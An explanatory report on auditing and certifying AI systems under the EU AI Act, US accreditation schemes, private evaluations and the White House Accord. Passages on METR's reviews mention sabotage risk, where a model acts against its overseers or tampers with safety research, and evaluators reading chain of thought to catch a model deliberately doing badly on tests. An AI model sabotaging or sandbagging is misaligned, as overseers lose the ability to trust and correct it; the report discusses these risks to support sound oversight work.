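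This order of steps is reasonable here because the assessor can find the cause by counting photographs in the training data. It would be less suitable for a fault that leaves no trace in the data or in ordinary tests. For example, if someone had altered the model to ignore a particular face, the notified body might need to inspect the model to find out, but it would struggle to explain why access was necessary before it had any sign of a problem.

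### Refusal, retraining and appeal

The notified body decides that the training data contained too few older women to meet the Act's data requirement. It refuses the certificate and must explain in detail what was wrong with the data. The supplier then has to retrain the system before it can apply for a new assessment. Raising the match threshold would reduce false alarms, but the system would still fail the data requirement.

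If the supplier disagrees with a notified body's decision, including one on a certificate, it can appeal. Article 44 of the Act requires an appeal procedure but does not specify how it should work. An appeal might make sense if the two sides disagree about whether the test photographs were fair. It would be less useful if the supplier wants to start selling soon, since retraining might be quicker.

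In exceptional cases, a market surveillance authority can let a system go on sale before the assessment ends, under a derogation in Article 46 that the Future of Privacy Forum's guide includes. It can do so for reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health, so an airport that wants to keep out shoplifters would be unlikely to qualify. The authorization lasts for a limited period.

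### From certificate to CE mark

Suppose the supplier adds photographs, retrains the software and applies again. This time the false match rate for women over 65 is close to that for other travellers. The notified body issues a Union technical documentation assessment certificate, which identifies the system and gives its conclusions and any conditions. A condition might limit the watchlist to 1,000 people to reduce false alarms.

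The certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system, such as this one, and at most five for AI in a product under Annex I. The notified body can extend it repeatedly, by up to the same period each time, after a reassessment. Because AI can change a lot in four years, the certificate's value depends on the checks made after it is issued.

Finally, the supplier signs an EU declaration of conformity, registers the system in an EU database, and adds the CE mark with the notified body's identification number beside it. The database entry includes a copy of the certificate, but the full decision with its reasons goes only to the supplier. An airport that wants to read about the first refusal should ask for both decisions before signing a contract.

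The CE mark lets the supplier put the system on the EU market, but it does not settle every legal question about the system's use. Data protection law still applies to scanning travellers' faces, and the airport may have no legal basis for doing so. Jacobs and colleagues warn that the mark is also no defense against a product liability claim. A traveller whom the guards injure after a false match could still sue.

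### Audits and later changes

After issuing the certificate, the notified body periodically audits the supplier to check that it follows its quality management system. The supplier must let the notified body visit the places where engineers design, develop and test the software. The notified body gives the supplier an audit report and may run further tests on the certified system. Annex VII does not specify how often these audits must happen.

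Jacobs and colleagues consider this surveillance essential for AI because a system that keeps learning may become less accurate or more biased in ways an inspector cannot predict from a single visit. Much then depends on whether the company notices and responds. Internal control includes no such surveillance, so a provider of hiring software assesses its own quality management once and no notified body checks it afterwards.

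The supplier must also tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the system's intended purpose. The notified body can approve a limited change by adding a supplement to the certificate. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, even if the airport keeps using the system and nobody resells it. The term covers changes that the supplier did not plan for in the original assessment and that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose.

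For the airport's system, the rules might work like this:

- The supplier adapts the software to a new camera, and tests show that the error rates stay the same. A supplement would probably be enough.
- The supplier replaces the recognition model with one it has trained from scratch. The old test results no longer describe the system, so it would probably need a new assessment.
- The software adjusts itself each month to changes in lighting, within limits that the supplier described in its original documentation. The Act does not count such planned changes in a learning system as substantial.
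- The supplier starts to market the system for recognizing travellers' emotions. This is a new purpose, so a certificate for finding barred people would not cover it.

Planned changes help both the company and the notified body, because a company could hardly wait for an assessor every month. But the notified body has to judge the limits of those changes in advance. If it approves a very wide range, the system could change a great deal over four years without a new assessment.

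The notified body also depends on the supplier to report changes. A supplier that installed a new model without reporting it would break the rules, and the next audit might reveal the change, but by then the cameras could have been using the model on travellers for months.

### Can reading documents reveal how a system behaves?

A critic could object that a notified body mostly checks paperwork. A company can describe its software accurately and still not know how well it works for an elderly traveller in a dim corridor. In the example, the average in the documents was correct, but the main problem didn't show up until someone ran the software.

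Notified bodies can test behavior, so the objection is too strong if it means they cannot. Annex VII lets them demand new tests and requires them to run their own if the provider's tests are inadequate. They can test again during audits. They can also examine the training data, unlike NIST in its face recognition tests. In the example, the notified body could connect the false alarms to the missing photographs and require the supplier to retrain the system.

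But Annex VII requires the notified body to examine documents in every case, and to run tests only when it is dissatisfied with the provider's tests. An easily satisfied assessor never has to run the software, and might miss the problem with older women by accepting the average result. An assessor that hopes for repeat business could also have a reason not to question the results, though that depends on how well the independence rules work.

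The annex is also unclear about whether a notified body must meet the strict conditions for access to the model before it can run the system. Its rule on direct testing would make little sense if the notified body could not use the system, so those conditions presumably cover only access to the model's inner workings. But a provider could argue that any use of a trained model counts as access to it, and that the notified body must therefore exhaust every other method before testing the system.

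The documents would still be needed even with more testing. Jacobs and colleagues argue that examining a learning or opaque system without looking at the organization behind it is inconclusive. A test in January 2028 cannot show how the software will perform after 30 monthly adjustments, but the company's records may show whether anyone is checking its performance.

The high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, so nobody yet knows how often notified bodies will test systems themselves. A planned standard, prEN 18285, may make their practice more consistent. VDE, a German certification body, says it will set out assessment phases and the types of evidence needed for each of the Act's requirements. If the final version requires assessors to run their own accuracy tests on every biometric system, they could no longer issue a certificate based only on the provider's results.

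## Who approves and supervises the auditors?

An airport buying face recognition cannot easily tell from a certificate whether the notified body that issued it questioned the provider's test results. EU law therefore requires a public authority to examine each notified body before it starts work and to monitor it afterwards. The United States approves assessors in several other fields, but no federal scheme approves AI auditors. The six companies in the White House Accord must therefore hire external auditors by December 31 without an official list to choose from.

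### How a firm becomes a notified body

Under the amended AI Act (reproduced with the changes marked in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), a software-testing laboratory in Dublin that wants to certify face recognition systems must apply to a notifying authority in Ireland, the member state where it is established. It cannot choose the most lenient authority in Europe unless it sets up a company in that authority's country.

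In its application, the laboratory describes the assessments it wants to do, the procedures it would follow and the types of AI system it claims to understand. It also encloses an accreditation certificate if it has one. Each member state has a single national accreditation body, which examines a laboratory's staff, methods and records, and usually watches it at work. A state can let this body handle the whole assessment of would-be notified bodies and their later monitoring.

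Under the AI Act, a laboratory can apply to the notifying authority with either an accreditation certificate or documents proving that it meets the same requirements. In either case, the officials who decide on the application must not be the ones who assessed the laboratory. The authority also must not do conformity assessments or sell consultancy, so it does not compete with the firms it approves.

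If the authority approves the laboratory, it notifies the Commission and the other member states electronically. The Commission runs a database of notified bodies called NANDO (New Approach Notified and Designated Organisations). The 2026 amendments added a list of codes for types of AI system, which each notification must use. An approval therefore covers only defined kinds of work, and a laboratory approved for biometrics could not use that approval to certify the software in a lift.

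The Commission and the other states then have two weeks to object if the laboratory is accredited, and two months if it is not. If anyone objects, the Commission consults the member state and the laboratory, then decides whether the approval is justified. If nobody objects, the laboratory can start work, and the Commission adds it to a public list with its identification number and the activities it may carry out.

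The right to object matters because a provider can choose any notified body in the EU. A supplier in Spain could hire the Dublin laboratory and sell its certified system to an airport in Madrid, where travellers would then depend on how carefully Irish officials had examined the laboratory. Spanish officials would have only two weeks to object, which is not long to investigate a laboratory in another country. They would probably have to trust the Irish accreditation unless they already knew of a problem.

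An American auditor could also do this work, but only if the EU had an agreement with the United States that covered it. The auditor would have to meet the same requirements as a European one or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

### What the laboratory has to prove

Article 31 of the Act requires the laboratory to be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of any other operator with an economic interest in that system, and of the provider's competitors. The rule on competitors protects the provider, since a laboratory owned by a rival might fail a good product.

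The laboratory's managers and assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, although the laboratory may use an assessed system that it needs for its own operations. They also may not do anything that might conflict with their independence of judgment, particularly consultancy. If the laboratory had advised the airport's supplier on collecting training photographs, it could hardly judge impartially whether those photographs were good enough. The article does not stop the laboratory from charging the supplier for the assessment.

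The laboratory must always have sufficient administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI and the Act's requirements. It can subcontract some of the work if the provider agrees, but it remains fully responsible and must have enough expertise to judge the subcontractor's work. The article does not define "sufficient", so the notifying authority needs people who understand AI well enough to judge the laboratory's expertise.

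The laboratory also needs "appropriate" liability insurance, unless the state accepts liability or carries out the assessment itself. The article sets no minimum sum.

The laboratory's staff must keep what they learn secret, except from the notifying authority or where the law requires disclosure. This makes it safer for a supplier to hand over its training data. It also means an assessor who finds a serious fault normally can't warn the airport directly and would have to report it to the authority.

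### What changed in 2026

Most of the changes to designation help organizations, such as medical device certifiers, that are already notified bodies under other laws. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers wanted to avoid duplicated work without lowering the level of scrutiny. A body can now submit one application and go through one assessment for both the AI Act and the product law. A body designated under several product laws has to apply under the AI Act only once, and the new designation covers all of them.

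The single procedure is available only where the product law also provides for it. A body that certifies medical devices will still face two procedures if the medical device rules don't set up a joint one, though it can reuse its existing certificates. Future of Life Institute's *Article 29* compares the old and new versions of the text and shows that these certificates could previously "support" a new designation and can now "support and expedite" it.

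Existing bodies also received a temporary power to assess the AI in the products they already certify, even if they have not yet been designated under the AI Act. They can use it only if their earlier approval covered their independence, integrity and expertise. According to the recitals, this power lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026, and the Act itself requires these bodies to apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

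The high-risk rules for AI in regulated products do not apply until 2 August 2028, so the temporary power will mostly help manufacturers that want a certificate early. A body that applies on the last possible day will have about six months to obtain its designation before its customers need it. According to the recitals, bodies can also apply after the 18 months, which is hard to reconcile with a deadline.

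None of this shortens the procedure for the Dublin laboratory, because face recognition has no product-safety law of its own under which the laboratory could already have been designated.

### How many notified bodies are there for AI?

The Commission's public list is the authoritative record of which laws and activities each notified body is designated for. Firms' own claims can mislead, because the Commission gives each body a single identification number even if it is designated under several laws. A firm that certifies lifts can truthfully call itself a notified body, print its number and offer "AI Act services" without being designated under the AI Act. A buyer therefore has to check which law and which activities the listing covers.

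Probably very few bodies, if any, have been designated so far. National authorities have been able to use the designation rules since August 2025, but in May 2026 Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, wrote that designation could begin only after further measures at EU and national level. It thought designation might begin in early 2027, which would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and assess the devices.

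Team-NB's members would have to go through these procedures, so they have an interest in emphasizing how difficult they are. But the European Commission had already acknowledged delays in designating both national authorities and assessment bodies when it proposed the amendments in 2025.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale. An overview from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organization, describes the position on 17 June 2026:

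| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both types of authority designated | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| A proposal, an announcement or only one type designated | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither designated | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

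None of the 12 states in the middle row had finished designating a notifying authority. Eleven had at least proposed one, while Portugal had not identified any. In total, 18 of the 27 states had no designated notifying authority more than ten months after the deadline. The number may have fallen since then, because the lower house of Poland's parliament had just passed its law and Germany's law made progress in July.

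Official lists can also be out of date. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists each country's main contact for market surveillance, but in April 2026 it named only eight, three of them provisional. Denmark had no entry, although its law designating the authorities had been in force since August 2025.

The lack of a notifying authority does the most harm in biometrics. For AI in regulated products, the authority that already approves assessors under the product law handles the single application by default, so a medical device body may be able to apply even if its government has done nothing new. A face recognition laboratory in Vienna has no such authority to apply to. An Austrian supplier is less affected because it can hire a notified body from another country once one exists.

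### Germany's approach

Germany plans to build on its existing authorities. Different authorities approve notified bodies for different products, and Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, does so for radio equipment. It expects each authority to take on the matching work under the AI Act, unless lawmakers decide otherwise. An existing notified body would then apply to the authority for its sector, such as Bundesnetzagentur, to extend its approval to AI.

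This should save time, because the authority already knows the firm. But an assessor can be very good at measuring radio interference and know little about training data, so the authority must not treat the extension as a formality.

Biometric systems need a new arrangement for approving and supervising auditors. In February 2026 the German cabinet adopted a draft law that names Bundesnetzagentur as both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, cleared the way for the law in July, according to *KI-MIG*, a statement from TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV inspection companies. The association welcomed concentrating market surveillance at Bundesnetzagentur and called for effective supervision to be set up quickly.

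When one agency does both jobs, inspectors who find a dangerous system on the market can tell their colleagues which notified body certified it. But the agency may be reluctant to publicize a failure by a notified body it approved. Cyprus has also combined the two roles, in its Commissioner of Communications, while Slovenia has five notifying authorities for different types of AI.

### Keeping watch on approved bodies

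Once the Dublin laboratory starts work, it must tell the notifying authority about every certificate it issues, refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws. The authority can also demand any relevant document, including those providers gave the laboratory. If the laboratory never refuses a certificate, the authority will notice, but it will have to read the files to learn whether the laboratory is lax or its customers are careful.

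Whether the authority finds careless work depends on how many files it reads. If the laboratory completes 100 assessments in a year and does five carelessly, an authority that picks two files at random has about a 10% chance of picking at least one of the five. With 20 files, the chance rises to about 68%. Its staff must also recognize the carelessness. The Act calls for regular monitoring but does not specify how often the authority must visit or how many files it must read.

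If the authority has good reason to think the laboratory no longer meets the requirements, it must investigate without delay and let the laboratory respond. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The Commission can also investigate, and it can withdraw the designation itself if it finds that the laboratory falls short and the Irish government does not act. This prevents a government from protecting a favored local firm indefinitely.

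Withdrawal has consequences for the laboratory's customers. Suppose the authority withdraws the designation on 1 March 2030, and the airport's supplier holds one of the laboratory's certificates:

- By 11 March, the laboratory must inform the supplier.
- The authority reviews the laboratory's certificates and has three months, counted from when it announced the withdrawal, to report to the Commission and the other states. It must have the laboratory suspend or withdraw any certificate that it should not have issued.
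- If the supplier's certificate was properly issued, it can remain valid until 1 December. The supplier's national authority must confirm that the system poses no risk, and another notified body must agree in writing to take responsibility for it.
- The new body has until 1 March 2031 to complete its own assessment. This is three months after the certificate would normally expire, so the supplier may need one of the extensions that the Act allows.

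If no other notified body will take responsibility, the supplier loses its certificate even if its system is sound. This is a real danger while there are so few notified bodies. The shortage also gives the authority a reason to tolerate a mediocre one, because closing it could interrupt the sale of many good products. A suspension does less damage, since existing certificates can remain valid if the authority confirms within a month that they pose no risk and sets a timetable for fixing the problem.

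### American models for approving auditors

Anyone in the United States can offer AI audits without a federal license. But NIST already approves laboratories through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program. NIST's experts examine a laboratory's staff, equipment and procedures, then accredit it for particular kinds of test.

The federal Election Assistance Commission uses such accreditation when it certifies voting machines. NIST evaluates laboratories and recommends suitable ones to the commission, which decides whether to accredit them. Manufacturers send their machines to an accredited laboratory for testing, and the commission uses the laboratory's report to decide whether to certify them. A similar program for AI could use private laboratories to do far more evaluations than CAISI's staff could manage.

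Under FedRAMP, the federal cloud-security program, an approved private assessor normally tests the security of an outside company's cloud service and writes a report before a federal agency uses the service. An independent accreditation body checks the assessor's competence, and the assessor may not judge a service it helped the company prepare. A federal agency then reads the report and decides whether to authorize the service, whereas a notified body issues the certificate itself.

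Both American programs rely on settled methods. A cloud assessor works from a detailed catalog of security controls, which cover matters such as who can read stored data and how the company records access. No comparable catalog exists for deciding whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release. An accreditor could confirm that an auditor had skilled staff and no conflicts of interest, but would struggle to confirm that the auditor's method worked.

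### A proposal for federal research centers

Approval might also be useful where the government does the testing. Executive Order 14409 set up the classified benchmark that determines which models count as covered frontier models. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the director of the NSA both helps set the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it. No outside expert could notice if the benchmark were badly designed.

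The director has to consult other officials before designating a model, but they all work for the same administration. The benchmark is also secret, so outside researchers can't check it the way they can check CAISI's published evaluations.

Liu proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centers as third-party assessors. These research organizations, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, as agencies do in FedRAMP.

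Liu concedes that another assessor would take time and money, but considers the cost manageable because the centers already have defense contracts. Time may be the harder problem because the order gives the government at most 30 days with a model before its release to trusted partners. If an agency needs two weeks to run the benchmark, a center that starts afterwards would have about two weeks to repeat the work and report any errors. The agency and the center could test at the same time, but the developer would then have to support both.

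Under the proposal, the centers would be independent of developers but not of the NSA, which is part of the Department of Defense. The department would appoint the centers and already pays for much of their work. Liu considers their existing relationships with the agencies in charge of the benchmark an advantage. Those relationships would help a center start quickly, but they might make it reluctant to tell the NSA that its threshold was wrong. A center that also reported to Congress would be freer to disagree.

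Liu also wants NIST to consult the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, then publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive early access to models. The criteria would be based on what a partner does. No public criteria exist at present, so a power company that the government leaves out can't tell whether officials judged it fairly.

### Licensed verifiers in the states

States could approve auditors themselves. In 2025 California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813. The bill was an early model for the licensed verifiers that the federal FRONTIER Act later called independent verification organizations. Under an early version, a private organization would submit a plan for keeping AI risks acceptable. If the state's attorney general found the plan good enough, the organization could certify models and applications. The attorney general could later revoke the approval,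 for instance if the organization lost its independence.

A developer would not have needed a certificate to sell its model, but it would have had a strong reason to seek one, because it could have used the certificate as a defense in court if the model later injured someone or damaged property. If the attorney general had approved a careless verifier, an injured person might have lost a case that they would otherwise have won. The EU's system avoids that danger because a CE mark is no defense against a product liability claim.

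The models differ mainly in what the approved assessor's work leads to:

| Model | Who approves the assessor | What follows from a good result |
|---|---|---|
| EU notified bodies | A national notifying authority | The assessor issues a certificate, and the provider can complete the steps for the CE mark |
| US voting machine laboratories | The Election Assistance Commission, on NIST's recommendation | The commission can certify the machine |
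| FedRAMP assessors | An accreditation body and FedRAMP | A federal agency can authorize the cloud service |
| Liu's proposal for research centers | The Department of Defense | Federal agencies have a second opinion when they decide a model's status |
| SB 813, early version | California's attorney general | The developer gains a defense in some lawsuits |

### How much should a buyer rely on approval?

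If the airport finds the Dublin laboratory on the Commission's list with the right code, it knows that a public authority has examined the laboratory's independence and expertise, that the laboratory must carry insurance, and that someone has the power to remove it from the list. The airport cannot get the same assurance from a private auditor's website.

But the authority examined the laboratory, not the face recognition system. Even a good laboratory can give a difficult case to an inexperienced assessor. Approving a laboratory also doesn't clarify vague criteria, such as the Act's "appropriate" level of accuracy.

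Expertise can become outdated too. Suppose the authority approved the laboratory in 2027, after its engineers had spent years testing software that compares still photographs. By 2030, suppliers might be selling systems that recognize people by the way they walk. The laboratory must update its documents when relevant changes occur, but both it and the authority's staff may fail to notice that its knowledge is out of date. Before relying on the certificate, the airport should ask which tests the laboratory ran on this system and whether it had assessed anything similar before.

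## How does private auditing work when no government approves the auditor?

An auditor that no government has approved sees only what the developer agrees to show it, whereas the AI Act lets a notified body require a provider to hand over training data. The auditor and developer agree on scope, access, payment and publication in a contract, which they usually keep secret. But OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts. The nonprofit METR, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI, has published several of its reviews and explained how it did them.

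### What an evaluator agrees to

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes several kinds of outside testing. In an independent evaluation, an outside team runs its own tests on a model, often before release. OpenAI also asks specialists, such as biologists, to try a model on tasks from their field and score how much it would help a beginner.

Sometimes outsiders review OpenAI's tests instead of running their own. Before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, OpenAI tested whether a criminal could retrain it to help with biological weapons or hacking. Few organizations outside the big labs can run that experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors. It changed the experiment in response to their recommendations, and published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

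OpenAI's outside evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement. By default they get a model that is public or nearly ready for release, but OpenAI gives them more access where it thinks a safety question requires it. For GPT-5, teams testing hacking and biology received versions with and without safeguards. Several others could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, which may help an evaluator notice that the model is deliberately doing badly on a test. Where needed, OpenAI also agreed not to retain test data, which helps keep an evaluator's private questions out of later training.

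OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either money or free use of its models, and says the compensation never depends on the results. Some assessors decline it. METR is funded mainly by donations and has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses significant free access to their models.

The developer has most control over publication. Under the contract extract that OpenAI released, an evaluator may use its findings for research but must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing them. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the extract does not limit the grounds on which the company can refuse.

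Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that is not public on the proposed publication date, and anything the evaluator learned by using it. Each version of a model counts separately. If an evaluator tests a version without safeguards in July and OpenAI releases only the ordinary version in August, the July results stay confidential. Those results are the best evidence of what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards.

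OpenAI has approved publications, including reports on GPT-5 by METR and the security company Irregular, and one on o1 by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete half of the software tasks that would take a skilled person about two hours and 17 minutes. Outsiders can't tell how many reports OpenAI has refused or softened, because the terms of the agreements are also confidential.

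Evaluators have their own reasons for secrecy, because a leak could end their access. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six confidentiality levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model they are testing and who made it, and they refer to it by a codename. This must reduce the number of colleagues who can check their work.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

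Anthropic writes reports arguing that the risks from its models are low, and has let METR review several of these reports. METR starts from the company's argument and looks for weaknesses in it. This takes less time than building an independent case, but a reviewer who works from the developer's list of dangers is less likely to notice any the developer left out.

The first of these reviews, a pilot in autumn 2025, covered the risk of sabotage, in which a model acts against the interests of the people using or overseeing it, for example by tampering with safety research. Anthropic gave METR a fuller version of its report than the public would get, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR judged that Anthropic's redactions in the public version were justified on balance. Readers of that version therefore had at least an outside opinion on whether Anthropic was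 withholding something it should have disclosed.

In February 2026 Anthropic shared with METR an unredacted report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published its review on March 12. It released two versions of the review, one for the February report and one for a revised draft from March. An appendix describes the differences, so readers can see what changed while the two organizations were talking. METR found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but criticized the reasoning in several places. Its main disagreement was about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment testing was, meaning how likely the testing was to catch a model with bad intentions.

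METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the section of Anthropic's risk report making this argument did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then planned changes, and METR took them into account in a second review. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's evidence included five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions depended on evidence that the public could not see.

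So a private evaluator can publish an unwelcome finding about a company that controls its access. But the review appeared in May, about three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. That was too late to affect the release decision, though the review could still improve the company's argument that the model was safe to release.

### A proposal for deeper audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe what a more thorough private audit would involve. They surveyed outside assessments of frontier AI as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. Developers sometimes did not name their evaluators, and often updated a system without giving anyone the chance to reassess it. Few assessments covered how companies made safety decisions.

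Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because an auditor who tests a chatbot and finds it safe can still misjudge the danger. The company might be using a more powerful model internally with fewer safeguards. It might give the chatbot new tools a week after the audit, or build it into an agent that combines many harmless steps into a harmful action. Or it might store the model on a poorly protected server, where a thief could copy it and run it without the filters the auditor tested. The researchers call such mistakes "abstraction errors", because the auditor has treated one part of the company as if it represented the whole.

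No audit can rule out every such error, so they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much an auditor checked and how much it took on trust. The costs are loose estimates:

| Level | Time | What the auditor gets | What it could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, and some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed models | $300,000 to $600,000 |
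| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Deeper access to key systems, safety records, and interviews with staff | Problems in areas it did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Full access to all models, relevant staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that involves compromised monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

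Suppose a company says a filter stops its model from helping anyone make a virus. At AAL-1, the auditor would spend a few weeks trying to get past the filter and would read the company's description of it, but would have to trust that the same filter runs in the public product. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat a sample of the company's own tests, ask engineers how they decide to change the filter, and check that the model it tested is the one customers use. At AAL-3, the auditor could look for other models running without the filter by searching records of the company's computing power for undisclosed training runs.

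At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company may be trying to deceive them. Several teams would work separately, test samples of the hardware for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who reported hidden computing power. Such an audit might be needed to verify an agreement on AI between the United States and China. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-4 infeasible today, but thought in January that it might be ready by late 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

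The paper's 48 authors recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI for now, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the authors work at METR, and others work at Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, so several have a professional interest in more auditing. That does not make their ranking wrong, and placing existing work on the lowest of four levels does not flatter it.

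Brundage and colleagues' proposal differs most from the EU's system in how it keeps findings current. In the EU, a notified body's certificate can last four years. Under the proposal, each finding would state the conditions on which it depends, such as the model version and its safety settings, and would lapse automatically if any of them changed materially. Auditors would study matters that change slowly, such as who is responsible for safety, once or twice a year, and review major releases and incidents as they happened. Software would monitor the model's behavior for day-to-day changes. The plan faces an obstacle because nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to count as material.

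Under the proposal, if a company refused access without good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavorable conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors do. A contract like OpenAI's would make that conclusion hard to publish, because the evaluator needs the company's approval first.

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors to government ones partly because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts. They also think it dangerous for a single institution to have too much power over AI. But they want public authorities to set minimum standards for auditors and punish negligent ones, so they are criticizing the present arrangement as well as defending private auditing.

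### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 commits six of the largest AI companies to outside audits but includes no such supervision. As Mascellino describes the two-page document, companies that train and deploy frontier models should:

1. monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models do not break into other systems

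2. have an internal team check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems

3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls are working

4. have an independent committee of the board oversee this work and receive the auditors' reports

Trump told reporters that the voluntary accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he also called the accord "almost like a constitution, in a way" and said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

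The accord originally had no deadlines, but on December 3 the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which the Director of National Intelligence chairs. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House said each company "will aim to" hold a board committee meeting by the same date to review its compliance, The Jerusalem Post reported.

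The companies have to hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due, so an auditor that signs in December may have to agree a price and a scope without knowing what it will be checking. The board committee is also unlikely to have a thorough audit to discuss in January, because even the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' levels takes at least a few weeks, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline.

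The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One developer might hire a firm to audit controls that the firm helped design, and might leave the largest risks out of the contract. Customers could then mistake a favorable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

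Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the quality of their work, and recommends accreditation where appropriate. These rules would suit a firm that is already accredited and could exclude some of its competitors. Another auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). According to its summary, a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

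Both critics would profit from stricter rules, but the gaps are real. The accord's third commitment is also harder to meet than it looks, because it calls for the auditor to say whether the company's controls are working. According to Brundage and colleagues, an AAL-1 audit cannot detect differences between a company's documents and its practice. The auditor would need something closer to AAL-2, with interviews, internal records and several months. The signatories can easily afford the $1 million or more that this might cost, but the accord's wording would still let them hire an auditor for only three weeks.

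The four commitments, as reported, also do not include a promise to publish anything. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, so if a company chooses a lenient auditor, customers and the public may never see enough of the work to find out.

### Local Law 144

Unlike the audits in the accord, the bias audits under New York City's Local Law 144 are compulsory, but employers still choose their own unlicensed auditors. The law, enforced since July 2023, covers software that screens or ranks people for jobs or promotions. Employers must also post a summary of the audit on their websites and notify candidates. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), penalties start at $500 for a first violation and rise for later ones.

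The city's rules define a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", as *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) notes. The auditor must at least calculate how often the software selects people of each race and sex, and of each combination of the two. It then compares every group with the one that does best:

Impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

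Suppose a retailer's software selects 100 of 400 white men (25%), the highest rate for any group, and 54 of 300 black women (18%). The impact ratio for black women is 0.18 ÷ 0.25, or 0.72. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum and, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), doesn't oblige an employer to act on a disparity. The retailer could publish its 0.72 and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

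The ratio can also mislead when a group is small. If 12 Native American women apply and the software selects two of them, their impact ratio is 0.67. If it selects one more, the ratio rises to 1.00. A reader who saw only the ratio would not know that a single decision could make an apparently biased tool look fair.

The rules leave many other decisions to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they do not specify whether to audit the software alone or the whole hiring process around it, how the auditor should get access to the algorithm, or how to interpret the evidence. Suppose the retailer's software scores men and women equally, but its managers interview only the men on the list. Either kind of audit could comply with the law, but an audit of the software alone would miss the discrimination that an audit of the whole process would find.

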